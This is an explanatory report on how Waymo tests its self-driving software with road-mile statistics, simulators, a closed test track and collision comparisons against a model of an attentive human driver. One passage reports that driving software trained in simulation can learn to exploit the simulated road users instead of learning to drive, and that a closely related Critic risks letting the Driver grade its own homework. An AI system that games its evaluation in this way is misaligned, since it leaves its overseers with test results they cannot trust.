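# Waymo's use of simulation and structured testing to validate its automated driver

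## Why Waymo tests in simulation and on a closed course

Waymo is the self-driving car company of Alphabet, Google's parent. It began as a Google project in 2009 and became a separate company in December 2016. It now sells rides in cars with no human driver, and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) ranks it first in that business. Its automated driving system, the Waymo Driver, consists of the sensors, computers and software that do all the driving. Waymo has fitted versions of it to Lexus SUVs, Chrysler minivans, electric Jaguars and, in 2026, a purpose-built minivan called the Ojai.

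The Driver's operational design domain is the limited set of conditions in which Waymo designs it to be able to drive safely, including the areas, road types, speeds, weather, times of day and local traffic laws. The software will not plan a route that leaves the approved area. The domain changes often. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described an expansion that took about a week. Regulators can also narrow the territory. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles did so in November 2026, after recent incidents.

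For each new area and software version, Waymo must decide whether the Driver is safe enough to operate without a human driver. Counting crashes over many miles of driving does not work for deaths, mainly because fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate would take too many miles.

### What road miles can prove

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, worked out how many miles a fleet would need. Let r be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times. If a fleet has covered n miles and nobody has died, one can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below r once that chance has dropped to 5%:

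(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and, for a tiny r, ln(1 − r) is very nearly −r, so the required distance is about 3/r. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the required distance is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

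That calculation assumes no deaths. By the same method, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and even then the fleet would have shown only that it is no worse than the average human driver. If the cars are actually 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock estimate that an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 95% confidence would require 11 billion miles, or about five hundred years of driving for the same hundred cars. For a 5% improvement, they estimate 215 billion miles. Safer cars have fewer deaths to count, so measuring their fatality rate precisely takes longer.

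Less severe harms take fewer miles to test. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that it matches the human rate. For reported crashes of any kind, it needs 1.6 million crash-free miles. Road testing can therefore provide some evidence about ordinary crashes fairly early, but almost none about deaths. Waymo had driven 3.5 million miles on public roads by October 2017, a little over 1% of the 275 million needed for deaths.

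Software updates make this worse. The formula uses the same r for all n miles, but strictly speaking every update gives the Driver a new r. Discarding the whole record at each release would be excessive, because a change to how the car enters roundabouts probably doesn't affect how it drives on straight roads. But that is an engineer's judgement about which parts of the software affect which behaviour, and the miles driven before the update cannot confirm it. According to Kalra and Paddock, verifying a change in performance statistically would take many millions of miles of driving. A company that updates its software regularly cannot drive that far on the road for every update.

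During road testing, a trained human driver sits ready to take over, so a clean record reflects the performance of both the human and the car. Evaluating the Waymo Driver alone requires working out what it would have done if the human had not intervened.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to add other methods, including simulation and scenario tests, but warned that even these might not establish safety before the public starts riding.

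### Carcraft

Waymo's first well-known simulator, Carcraft, was named after the video game World of Warcraft. *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars* (Madrigal, 2017), an article in The Atlantic, gave the first outside account of it. James Stout, the engineer who created Carcraft, told Madrigal that the team at first used it mainly to replay moments when a test driver had taken over, to see what the car would have done. Simulating what would have happened had something been different is called counterfactual simulation.

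The simplest form of simulation is log replay, which reruns a recorded drive with new software while all the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Log replay is faithful as long as the new software drives as the old software did. If the simulated car brakes earlier or takes a gap that the real car did not take, the other road users don't react. Closed-loop simulation, in which they do react, avoids this problem but requires a model of how people behave in traffic.

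By 2017 Carcraft had models of the whole of Phoenix, Austin and Mountain View, including the lanes and the connections between them, curbs, stop signs and traffic lights. An engineer could choose a crossing and add cars, cyclists and pedestrians. These could follow rules of behaviour that Waymo had modelled from its road driving, or a precise script if the test needed one.

To create variations of a four-way stop, the engineer then lists what might matter (when each car arrives, how long it waits, how fast the cyclist is going) and sets a reasonable range for each. The software builds and runs all the combinations, a process Waymo calls fuzzing. Four quantities with five values each make 625 scenes, and the four-way stop that Madrigal saw had 800. Engineers then search the results for runs in which the car got stuck, took too long to decide or braked outside the desired range. Waymo's *On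 the Road to Fully Self-Driving* (2017), the company's first safety report, gives a similar example from a junction in Mesa, Arizona, where cars turn left on a flashing yellow arrow. Engineers varied the speed of oncoming traffic and the timing of the lights, and added joggers zigzagging across the road. According to Waymo, the car learned to inch forward and slot in behind the oncoming cars.

Most Carcraft simulations in 2017 left out a large part of the Driver. On the road, the system must first identify a pedestrian from laser, radar and camera data, but in these runs the engineers gave the software the pedestrian's position. Stout's reason was that other tests had already shown the system could recognise a wide variety of pedestrians. Skipping this step may have been sensible, and it saves a great deal of computing. Still, a good result in such a run showed only that the software could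 decide how to respond to a pedestrian whose position it had been given.

Madrigal's article gives an example of a problem on the road that led to tests on the track and in simulation. In Austin, Texas, a test car handled a multilane roundabout badly. Waymo's test course had a single-lane roundabout, which the team had thought was enough. Waymo then built a two-lane one there and drove it with staff in the other cars while the sensors recorded everything. Engineers loaded the recordings into the Carcraft simulator, where they could turn one car cutting off another into thousands of slightly different versions. Waymo then put the improved software back into the real cars.

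Madrigal watched a recording of a merge on this roundabout and then the simulated version. People kept confusing the two, so the team had put the word "Simulation" in red at the top of the screen. Both displays show wireframe boxes on a map, so the resemblance is weaker evidence of realism than it sounds. It matters more whether the simulated driver cuts in the way a Texan would, and Madrigal calls the behaviour of other people the hardest thing to simulate. Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's technology chief, made the same distinction two years later in Leftlane News' *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation* (2019). He defines fidelity as how well a simulator behaves and how representative it is of the real world, not how good it looks. Any shortfall in fidelity contributes to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's performance in simulation and on the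 road. Madrigal gives no figures on how the cars did at the Austin roundabout afterwards, which would be the most useful figures to have.

What simulation plainly did give Waymo was speed. Dolgov told Madrigal that a development cycle which had once taken weeks now took minutes.

### Counting virtual miles

A virtual mile is a mile that the software drives in a simulator. Madrigal reports that Waymo drove 2.5 billion virtual miles in 2016, compared with a little over 3 million miles on public roads. The road figure is probably a running total rather than a count for 2016 alone, because Kalra and Paddock count about 1.3 million road miles from 2009 to 2015, and Waymo gives 3.5 million for its first eight years. In 2017, up to 25,000 virtual cars were driving 8 million miles a day.

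Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) reported that the company had driven 10 million miles on the road by that October and expected to pass 7 billion in simulation by the end of the month. The simulated total reached 10 billion in July 2019. In April 2020, with the fleet parked because of the pandemic, Waymo's *Off road, but not offline* (2020) reported over 15 billion simulated miles, with about 20 million added each day, compared with 20 million road miles in total. The simulated total was over 20 billion by the end of 2020, according to an interview in Tech Brew (2021) that also credits simulation with roughly 80% to 85% of the company's progress. That percentage is an insider's impression and seems hard to measure.

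None of these virtual miles can go into the 3/r formula, even though the 2016 total alone was nine times the 275-million-mile requirement. The formula needs something like a fair sample of the driving the cars will actually do, but Waymo picks its virtual miles because they are "interesting", the company's word for encounters from which the engineers might learn something. For example, it simulates left turns across traffic in San Francisco because they require many more decisions than driving on a motorway at noon.

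This arguably makes a virtual mile worth more than a road mile. Huei Peng, who directed the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, told Madrigal that cutting out the boring parts could make a thousand miles as useful as a million. He has a point, since cruising on I-280 tests the software very little, but the comparison holds only if one knows how often each interesting encounter occurs in ordinary driving. Without that frequency, failures in chosen scenes cannot be converted into failures per road mile. Repetition also makes the miles less informative, because eight hundred versions of one four-way stop are not eight hundred independent encounters, and many virtual miles are the same scenes run again with newer software. Where the engineers had supplied the pedestrian's position, no number of miles could have exposed a failure to see him. I would read the totals only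 as a fair measure of how heavily Waymo was using its simulator.

### Castle

Some of what Carcraft left out has to be tested with a real car. In its structured tests, Waymo stages traffic situations on closed ground with real vehicles, people or dummies. These tests began in a car park opposite the Shoreline Amphitheatre in Mountain View. Steph Villegas, who had joined the project as a test driver in 2011, drove a truck there each week with a few colleagues and a load of dummies, cones, tricycles and fake plants. They wanted to test at higher speeds and with traffic lights and stop signs, and they repeatedly had to leave the car park during the concert season.

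The replacement was part of the former Castle Air Force Base at Atwater, in California's Central Valley. Axios' *Inside Waymo's self-driving car testing grounds* (2017) says Waymo began testing there about four years earlier. The site, which Waymo calls Castle, covered 91 acres in 2017 and 113 by 2020. It has residential streets, fast roads, driveways, cul-de-sacs, roundabouts and a railway crossing without trains, but hardly any buildings. Staff known as "foxes", from "faux", play the other road users by driving, cycling, jaywalking and climbing out of portable toilets at the roadside.

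Madrigal rode along for a cut-in test at 45 miles per hour. One employee sat behind the wheel and another watched the software on a laptop while a fox, a staff member playing another road user, overtook and swerved into their lane. The Waymo car braked smoothly, but the team wanted a conflict that would force hard braking, so they repeated the test many times with the other car coming in at different angles. Consumer Reports (2017) watched foxes posing as careless movers spill boxes into the road. The car stopped short, let an oncoming vehicle pass and drove around the boxes. The foxes repeated the scene twice with slightly different timing, and the recordings were to be used in Carcraft, Waymo's simulator.

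Villegas would not tell Consumer Reports how many times a test is repeated, only that the repetitions continue until the car has learned what it needs to. That rule is reasonable for development but gives weak proof of safety, because a car that passes a scene its engineers have been tuning it on may still fail a scene they never thought of. Waymo says in *The Waymo Driver's training regimen* (2020) that a wide variety of scenes teaches general skills that carry over to new situations. This is plausible, but testing it requires scenes the engineers have held back from tuning.

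Waymo's library of scenarios from Castle grew from more than 20,000 in 2017 to over 40,000 in 2020, not counting variations on each. The ideas came from national crash databases, events that test drivers had encountered on the road, engineers who wanted to try a new function, and staff suggestions. Some scenarios depict events that occur once in hundreds of millions of miles. Others are dull and awkward, such as following a garbage truck down a narrow street as it leaves empty bins behind it.

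After a track test at Castle, engineers can run hundreds of variations of it in simulation within seconds. They also use a real car to stage scenes that the Driver has already handled in simulation. If the real car behaves differently, either the simulator is wrong or the hardware is doing something the simulator doesn't model. Waymo later used the track in this way to check simulated collisions.

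Waymo also uses the track to test the sensors, computers, brakes and steering together with the software. These tests check whether the system can detect a speeding motorcycle at long range, and whether the car follows its planned path over a speed bump or a pothole. Waymo uses rain tunnels and heat chambers to test the effects of weather. When Madrigal asked about oil slicks and blown tyres, Dolgov replied that Waymo could simulate them, but that physical tests might be more worthwhile for some such problems.

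In 2017, Waymo tested each software change in simulation first, then in a few cars at the closed course with its most experienced drivers, then on a fixed route on public roads, before releasing it to the whole fleet. Closed-course testing is slow, and a driver who swerves on cue is only imitating one who failed to look.

Waymo has since moved on to newer simulators, beginning with Simulation City, which it presented as a way to explore rare events (Waymo, 2021). Less is public about Castle's recent work. *Waymo bought Apple's self-driving car proving ground for $220M* (Korosec and O'Kane, 2026) reported in June that Waymo still uses Castle, along with the Transportation Research Center in Ohio. The newly bought site covers almost 5,500 acres northwest of Phoenix. Chrysler once tested cars there, and Apple reportedly tested its own autonomous vehicles there. The site has a four-mile oval,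 a freeway course and a 115-acre mock city, which is slightly larger than all of Castle was in 2020.

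## How the simulators recreate traffic, sensors and rare events

### Log replay

A recorded drive contains the car's sensor output, along with the position and speed of every nearby road user, calculated from that output many times a second. Waymo (2017) said its simulator could recreate every mile the company had driven on the road. In log replay, the only new thing the computer calculates is the path the new software would take.

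Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, a blog post of August 2026, compares testing new software against recorded traffic to stepping into a video replay. If the new software slows for a pedestrian whom the old software passed, the car behind, which had no reason to slow in the recording, drives into the back of the simulated Waymo. The run then shows a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. The opposite error is harder to notice. A driver who braked in the recording to let the Waymo car merge will brake again even if the new software never signals, giving it a gap that nobody would have offered.

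Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured in *ReactSim-Bench* what happens when the self-driving car leaves its recorded path. They took 2,636 scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving, and gave the car a different but drivable path in each. When all other road users repeated their recorded movements, the car was in at least one collision in 83% of the scenes. The researchers had picked paths that would cause conflicts, so 83% is not the ordinary error rate of log replay. But replay is close to useless for simulating conflicts, which are what safety tests are about.

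### What would have happened without the test driver

Waymo's counterfactual method keeps the recording for as long as it can and models other people only where it must. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied it to 6.1 million miles that Waymo drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained drivers at the wheel. They added 65,000 miles without a driver, from January 2019 to September 2020. For each takeover by a test driver, the method runs as follows:

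1. The simulator takes the car's position, heading, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data.
2. The software version that was in the car that day carries on driving for a few simulated seconds.
3. The simulator checks whether the car's new path overlaps at any moment with the recorded position of another road user. If it doesn't, there is no contact.
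4. If it does, a model of human collision avoidance replaces that road user's recorded movement. The simulated person brakes or swerves after a response time, within the limits of human braking and steering.
5. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the object, the speed and the angle of impact, using national crash data.

The fourth step deals with the car that follows too closely in the replay example. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The rest led to 27 simulated contacts, and the cars also had 20 real ones. Two of the real contacts would have been somewhat worse without the takeover, so Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated versions instead, for totals of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. They counted every touch, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

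| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The two columns differ because a test driver can brake for a car that is running a stop sign but can do little about one coming up behind him. Without the simulations, the record would include one angled crash instead of fifteen, and angled crashes account for about a quarter of deaths on comparable American city roads. Five of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag were also simulated. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and in nearly all of them another road user had broken a rule or made some other mistake.

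These results depend on assumptions about how people behave. In one case, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because Schwall and colleagues assumed the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. That seems fair, but there would be no crash if the driver looked up in time. The human model also gives a single response to each situation, whereas real response times vary. Schwall and colleagues accept that some of the simulated crashes might not have happened, and that some of the takeovers with no simulated crash might have led to one if the other driver had been distracted. They suggest giving each possible outcome a probability instead. A smaller problem is that, after a takeover, the sensors recorded the road from where the human drove the car, which is not quite where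 the software would have driven it. Stopping the simulation after a few seconds limits the errors from both the human model and the sensor data.

This is one of two methods that Waymo calls simulated deployment, which estimates how a software version would perform in service. The other runs a version over large amounts of recorded driving. The choice of version matters for both methods. Schwall and colleagues used the 2019 software because the newer software already reflected lessons from these same takeovers, so a good score on them could have been misleading.

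### Road users who react

In a simulation of the few seconds after a takeover, the other driver only has to react, but in a longer closed-loop simulation he has to drive. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's researchers trained simulated road users on 1.1 million recorded stretches of driving.

The simplest way to train simulated drivers is to have a network predict what the recorded human did in each situation. But a small mistake can put the simulated car in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where it makes a larger mistake, and the errors keep growing. In ten-second scenes built from Waymo's own data, drivers trained this way had a collision 16.65% of the time, compared with 0.99% for the recorded humans, whose figure was partly due to measurement errors.

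Symphony runs sixteen versions of each scene in parallel. Every two simulated seconds, it scores them with another network, which is trained to tell simulated driving from recorded driving. The program then drops the worse half and copies the better half. This cut the collision rate to 1.84% but made the traffic less varied, with too few right turns. Igl and colleagues fixed this by giving each simulated driver a route at the start that the pruning could not change. The mix of turns recovered, and the collision rate was 1.80%.

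Errors still build up over time. In twenty-second scenes, the full method had collisions in 7.76% of runs, compared with 2.38% for the recordings. In the main experiments, only the Waymo car and one other vehicle reacted to their surroundings, while all others followed their recorded paths. The pruning may also make the method less useful for safety testing, since a network that gives typical driving higher scores could discard the drunk or careless drivers whom engineers most need to simulate.

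Waymo also runs a public contest for such models. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, each entrant's model receives one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how probable the real continuation is, judging from those 32 versions. It takes into account speeds and accelerations, distances and collisions between road users, and whether vehicles stay on the road and stop at red lights. There was no formal contest in 2026, according to Waymo's *Challenges*, but the leaderboards stayed open. The best score listed in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), from July, is 0.7855. Cars that continue at constant velocity score 0.3985, and the real recorded continuation scores 0.8330.

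The scale on which the problem looks nearly solved is odd. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, points out that collisions and leaving the road make up half the score, and that the recordings contain false instances of both. In her sample, 4.2% of recorded paths included a collision, almost certainly a labelling error, and 16.3% left the road. She then scored a driver that copied the recorded humans exactly, minus these errors. It got 0.72, which would have ranked it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Ten collisions in one run also lowered the score no more than one did.

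A weakness of the contest that matters more for Waymo's purposes is that the entrant's model drives both the self-driving car and the traffic, so it can steer both to avoid a collision. Waymo requires entrants to keep the two parts separate, so that a new version of the Driver could in principle replace the entrant's, but the scoring doesn't include that swap. Zhang and colleagues tested it with public models that they retrained on nuPlan. For the 2025 contest winner, the average number of road users per scene who were at fault in a collision with the self-driving car rose from 0.0099 to 0.1407 when the car followed its own path. Replaying recorded traffic gave 0.98, so learned road users are still a large improvement. One model scored higher than another on realism but reacted slightly worse to the car.

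Waymo's in-house simulated road users may well do better than these. Still, Zhang and colleagues mainly count collisions and rule-breaking, and a simulated driver that always gives way would do very well on such a test. That driver is more dangerous for validation than a clumsy one, because an engineer can look at a strange collision and dismiss it, but nobody reviews the thousands of runs in which all the simulated drivers gave way.

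### Simulation City

Waymo reportedly built Simulation City after finding "gaps" in Carcraft, but it does not appear to have published a list of them. Its 2021 announcement suggests that one gap was in testing whole trips. Simulation had commonly used short scenes, such as a single left turn, which show whether the Driver has a skill but not how its skills work together. Waymo designed Simulation City to generate entire journeys, from a 20-minute ride across San Francisco to an 11-hour truck run from Phoenix to Dallas, and to measure things like journey time and energy use.

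Simulation City also draws other people's behaviour at random from a statistical distribution. If a car is tailgating the Waymo at a junction, its driver will brake in time in most runs, but in a few he will be distracted and won't. Waymo says the spread of outcomes approaches what happens on the road as the number of variations grows, but it published no figures on how closely they match. If that is right, the simulator would show how often each encounter happens, which Carcraft's hand-picked scenes did not. Waymo had little driving of its own to compare with for the rarest events, so it used government crash data and studies that film ordinary drivers. For a city where it has never driven, Waymo loads a map and infers from other data how people there might behave, though the Austin roundabout suggests some caution about such inferences.

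Synthetic sensor data was the other large addition. Simulation City could generate the cloud of points that lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, would return from an invented street. It could also simulate raindrops on the sensors, fading light and solar glare. This data lets engineers test whether the software detects a pedestrian at all, a step that most Carcraft runs skipped in 2017.

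There are broadly two ways to make simulated sensor data. One is to reconstruct a recorded scene in three dimensions and render it from a new position. This stays close to what was recorded, but it fails in areas the sensors didn't capture. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which reconstructs scenes from dashcam video, has this problem because a forward-facing camera misses much of the street. The other way is to have a generative model fill in what is missing, and Waymo has moved toward this approach.

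### One model for Driver, Simulator and Critic

In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described three systems that come from the Waymo Foundation Model: the Driver, the Simulator that tests it, and the Critic, which looks for bad driving. One part of the model quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. A slower part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning car beside an open lane. A decoder then predicts what other people will do and proposes paths for the car.

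Waymo adapts the foundation model into three large "teacher" models, one each for the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. The teachers are too big to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo trains smaller "students" to reproduce their output. The Simulator keeps a compact description of the scene, including objects, their attributes and the road layout, and can generate camera and lidar data from it. The Driver learns by trial and error inside the Simulator while the Critic evaluates its driving.

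In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative simulator built on Genie 3. Genie 3 is a Google DeepMind model that produces interactive three-dimensional scenes and learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to output lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** The scene responds to the path the car takes, so engineers can ask what would have followed if the Driver had gone ahead instead of yielding.
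- **Scene layout.** Engineers can change the road and the traffic lights, place other road users and direct their behaviour.
- **Language.** A written prompt changes the weather or the time of day, or creates a whole scene.

Because the World Model generates what the sensors never recorded, the simulated car can take a completely different route from the original drive. Waymo says that reconstructions using Gaussian splats, which build a scene from many small translucent blobs fitted to the recorded images, break down visibly when the new route strays too far from the original. The World Model can also turn ordinary phone or dashcam video into what the Waymo Driver's sensors would have registered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant.

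Long scenes, such as two drivers negotiating a narrow lane, are harder to simulate because they need more computing and the picture tends to degrade. For these scenes, Waymo has a variant of the model that it says needs dramatically less computing, though it gives no numbers. If models that need less computing run most of the large-scale simulations, as the December design implies, their fidelity matters most, and a striking demonstration of the full model is weak evidence of it.

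Waymo's latest figure for simulated miles is ambiguous. In August 2026 it wrote that the Critic reviews the millions of miles its cars drive on the road every week "(and tens of billions in simulation)". If the simulated figure is weekly, it is at least seventy times the 2020 rate of 20 million miles a day. If it is a running total, it is unsurprising, because the 2020 rate alone would have brought the total to about 60 billion by then. The figure also does not show how many of the miles used generated sensor data.

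### A scene can look right and be wrong

A generated street can look convincing even if a car brakes harder than its tyres allow, the lidar returns lack the real sensor's noise, or a pedestrian turns into someone else after passing behind a van. Any of these errors could make a test too easy or too hard. Waymo announced the World Model with videos and interactive scenes but no measurements of how closely they match reality. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that there were no benchmark results or independent evaluations, and Waymo does not appear to have published any since.

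Independent work on other models suggests the worry is reasonable. *HelloWorld* (2026), which presents a driving model with seven matched camera views and lidar, argues that to be practical, such a model must cover a broad range of situations, respond to deliberate changes and keep working when fed its own earlier output, as well as produce better pictures. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026) finds that existing driving test suites score quality over fixed, short stretches. It proposes measuring how fast quality decays as a run gets longer and what happens when someone intervenes halfway. Its human judges rate visual quality separately from physical realism and from whether road users look the same when they reappear after being out of sight.

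Simulated vehicles can move unrealistically even when the model generates only their paths and no images. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested whether such models represent the physics behind the paths. One model's internal representation captured a vehicle's starting speed almost perfectly (an R² of 0.97, where 1 is perfect) but contained very little information about its acceleration during the manoeuvre (0.11), so a path can start at the right speed and still not follow the physics of a car.

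None of this work examined Waymo's model, and Waymo has far more data than these groups. Waymo could settle much of the question by running the same Driver on a recorded scene and a generated copy, then publishing how often the Driver detects different things or chooses a different path. This would work for ordinary scenes, but there is no recording of a tornado to compare with, and Genie 3 learned about tornadoes from flat video, which contains no lidar data. The World Model is therefore hardest to check in the situations where Waymo needs it most. How much this matters depends on the test. A roughly correct elephant may be enough to test whether the car stops for a very large animal, but testing whether lidar still works in a dust cloud requires accurate simulated noise.

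### Shared blind spots

The Driver, Simulator and Critic share a foundation model, so they may also share its errors. Agreement between them therefore provides less assurance than agreement between systems trained separately. For example, if the model has never properly learned that a low trailer can follow a truck on a long, thin bar, the Driver may try to cut between the truck and the trailer. The Simulator is unlikely to generate such a trailer, and the Critic may not flag the manoeuvre.

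*Waymax* (2023), which presents a simulator Waymo released for researchers, reports that driving software trained by trial and error in simulation can overfit to the simulated road users, learning to exploit their behavior instead of learning to drive among people. Testing the software with the same simulated road users would not reveal this problem.

Waymo acknowledged this danger in its August post, writing that without a discerning Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Using a Critic closely related to the Driver only partly solves the problem. Waymo's stronger argument is that the Critic also examines real driving. Real roads contain odd trailers whether or not the foundation model predicts them, and logs record hard braking and near misses even if no model identified the cause. Waymo also receives feedback from riders and local communities, and human engineers review the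 most complex cases.

The other safeguard is a separate validation layer in the car, which checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that risk a collision. Waymo calls this layer independent. It should catch a bad decision about a trailer that the car has detected. Whether it would catch a trailer that the car has missed depends on where it gets its data about the road. In its December description, Waymo wrote that the foundation model's own list of objects makes this validation possible, and that the model's decoder supplies signals for it. If the layer has no other source, it would also miss any object missing from that list.

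## Collision tests against a model of an attentive human driver

In Collision Avoidance Testing (CAT), Waymo runs the same simulated conflict with the Waymo Driver and with a computer model of an attentive human driver, then compares the results. The comparison matters because if the Waymo Driver hits a cyclist who swerved in front of it, whether that counts as a failure depends on what a good human driver would have done. CAT is one of twelve criteria in Waymo's approval process.

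*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of Waymo's collision avoidance testing (CAT). CAT covers only the responder role, in which the Waymo car has to react when another road user, the initiator, does something surprising. Waymo uses other methods to test for sensor failures and other faults.

### Building the scenarios

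Engineers describe each possible conflict by who is involved, where each party starts and finishes, what signs or lights control the road, and which manoeuvres they make. They list the combinations of these elements, then strike out conflicts that are outside the operational design domain or cannot happen, such as a crash between two oncoming cars that are both turning right. They also consider what could make a conflict harder, such as a steep hill, low sun or a parked van that blocks the view. They check the list against national crash records to see whether it has missed a known type of crash. Realistic speeds and accelerations come from dashcams, studies that film ordinary drivers and Waymo's own recordings.

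When Waymo prepares for a new city, it starts with its existing library of test scenes and looks for what is different about the city. Its cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in suburban Chandler, Arizona, so engineers added scenes in which someone breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

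Most scenarios begin as staged scenes on a test track such as Castle, with mannequins replacing people in the more dangerous ones. Staff cannot safely stage a near miss at full speed, so engineers change the other car's speed or position in the recording until a comfortable pass becomes an emergency. Some scenarios come from recordings of public roads. Engineers use synthetic sensor data for conflicts that are too fast for the track or need something it lacks, such as a light-rail line.

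Whatever the source, the Driver's perception software has to find the pedestrian in sensor data. The simulator also delays each part of the software by its 95th-percentile running time on the road, so the simulated car tends to respond late rather than early.

A scenario in which the human model always avoids a collision, or never can, does little to distinguish good driving from bad. To check for this, Waymo makes the model's responses faster and slower and tests whether its collision rate in each group of scenarios changes by a statistically significant amount. If it doesn't, engineers add scenarios to that group. Waymo does not use the Waymo Driver's scores in this check, which is a sensible protection against choosing tests the Driver is likely to pass.

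### The model driver

The human model is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. Its response time follows a straight line:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time runs from the first sign of the surprising action to when the evidence of a conflict is complete. If the car in front brakes hard, the ramp-up is short and the driver responds quickly. If it slows gradually, even an attentive driver takes longer to realise something is wrong. Waymo fitted the line to real crashes and near-crashes where the drivers were watching the road. Analysts mark the start and end of the ramp-up by hand, following set guidelines, so the benchmark involves some judgement.

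When NIEON responds, it brakes at up to 8.3 metres per second squared, reaching that level in just over a quarter of a second. The simulator tries braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then keeps the best result. A real driver has to choose one without knowing how each would turn out. Real drivers also sometimes look away from the road, so no human performs as consistently as NIEON.

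Waymo sets how quickly the NIEON model responds through a parameter, a. A smaller value makes the model respond sooner, which makes the test stricter. Waymo uses a smaller value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists because these collisions are more likely to cause severe injuries. Kusano and colleagues don't give the value for these conflicts or for others, so outsiders cannot tell whether NIEON responds like a quick attentive driver or a slow one.

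### The pass rule

Waymo sorts the scenarios into "safety groups" by the type of conflict and the other party involved. It also puts them into two broad classes, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. In every safety group and both classes, the Waymo Driver must do at least as well as NIEON on two counts:

- **Collisions.** This count leaves out contacts that do not involve the front of the Waymo car and those that occur while it is stationary.
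- **Serious-injury events.** These are collisions in which the estimated chance of a serious injury reaches a threshold. The threshold is 5% for crashes between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Grouping prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists. The rule is still inexact, because the paper elsewhere describes the target as "comparable or better" performance and doesn't specify how much worse would still be comparable. As with Carcraft's hand-picked scenes, passing also doesn't establish a crash rate, because Waymo doesn't weight scenarios by how often they occur.

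The evaluation for driverless service in San Francisco and Phoenix used over 13,000 scenarios in 35 safety groups, and 48% of the scenarios involved pedestrians or cyclists. The Waymo Driver met the rule on both counts, and Waymo ran the whole set again in simulated light fog. The simulator gives slightly different results each time. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, the 95th-percentile change in the collision score was 1.5% of a group's scenarios. Kusano and colleagues do not publish the scores for each group, so readers cannot tell whether any group passed by less than that.

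One new release had more simulated collisions than its predecessor in a group of tests where pedestrians cross in front of the car. The older software braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the release still met the rule.

That judgement seems reasonable, as squeezing past a pedestrian is bad practice even when it doesn't cause a collision. But the comparison with NIEON showed a difference of only one collision, partly because the Driver's new behaviour also changed the timing of NIEON's evasive action. NIEON's results can therefore depend on the software under test, and a comparison with them may understate how much worse the software has become.

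### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has also tested the Driver in reconstructions of fatal crashes. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and vehicle data recorders, without knowing that the client was Waymo or what the work was for. The researchers then removed cases unsuited to the test, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph or on roads that had since changed. They also did not put the Waymo Driver in place of motorcycles or heavy trucks.

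This left 72 crashes. The simulator replaced one human driver at a time with the Waymo Driver, in 91 simulations. In 52 of them, the Waymo Driver replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and it avoided every crash. That mainly shows that it does not run red lights or make the other errors that started these crashes. Avoiding such errors would save lives, but crashes caused by humans cannot reveal mistakes that only an automated driver would make.

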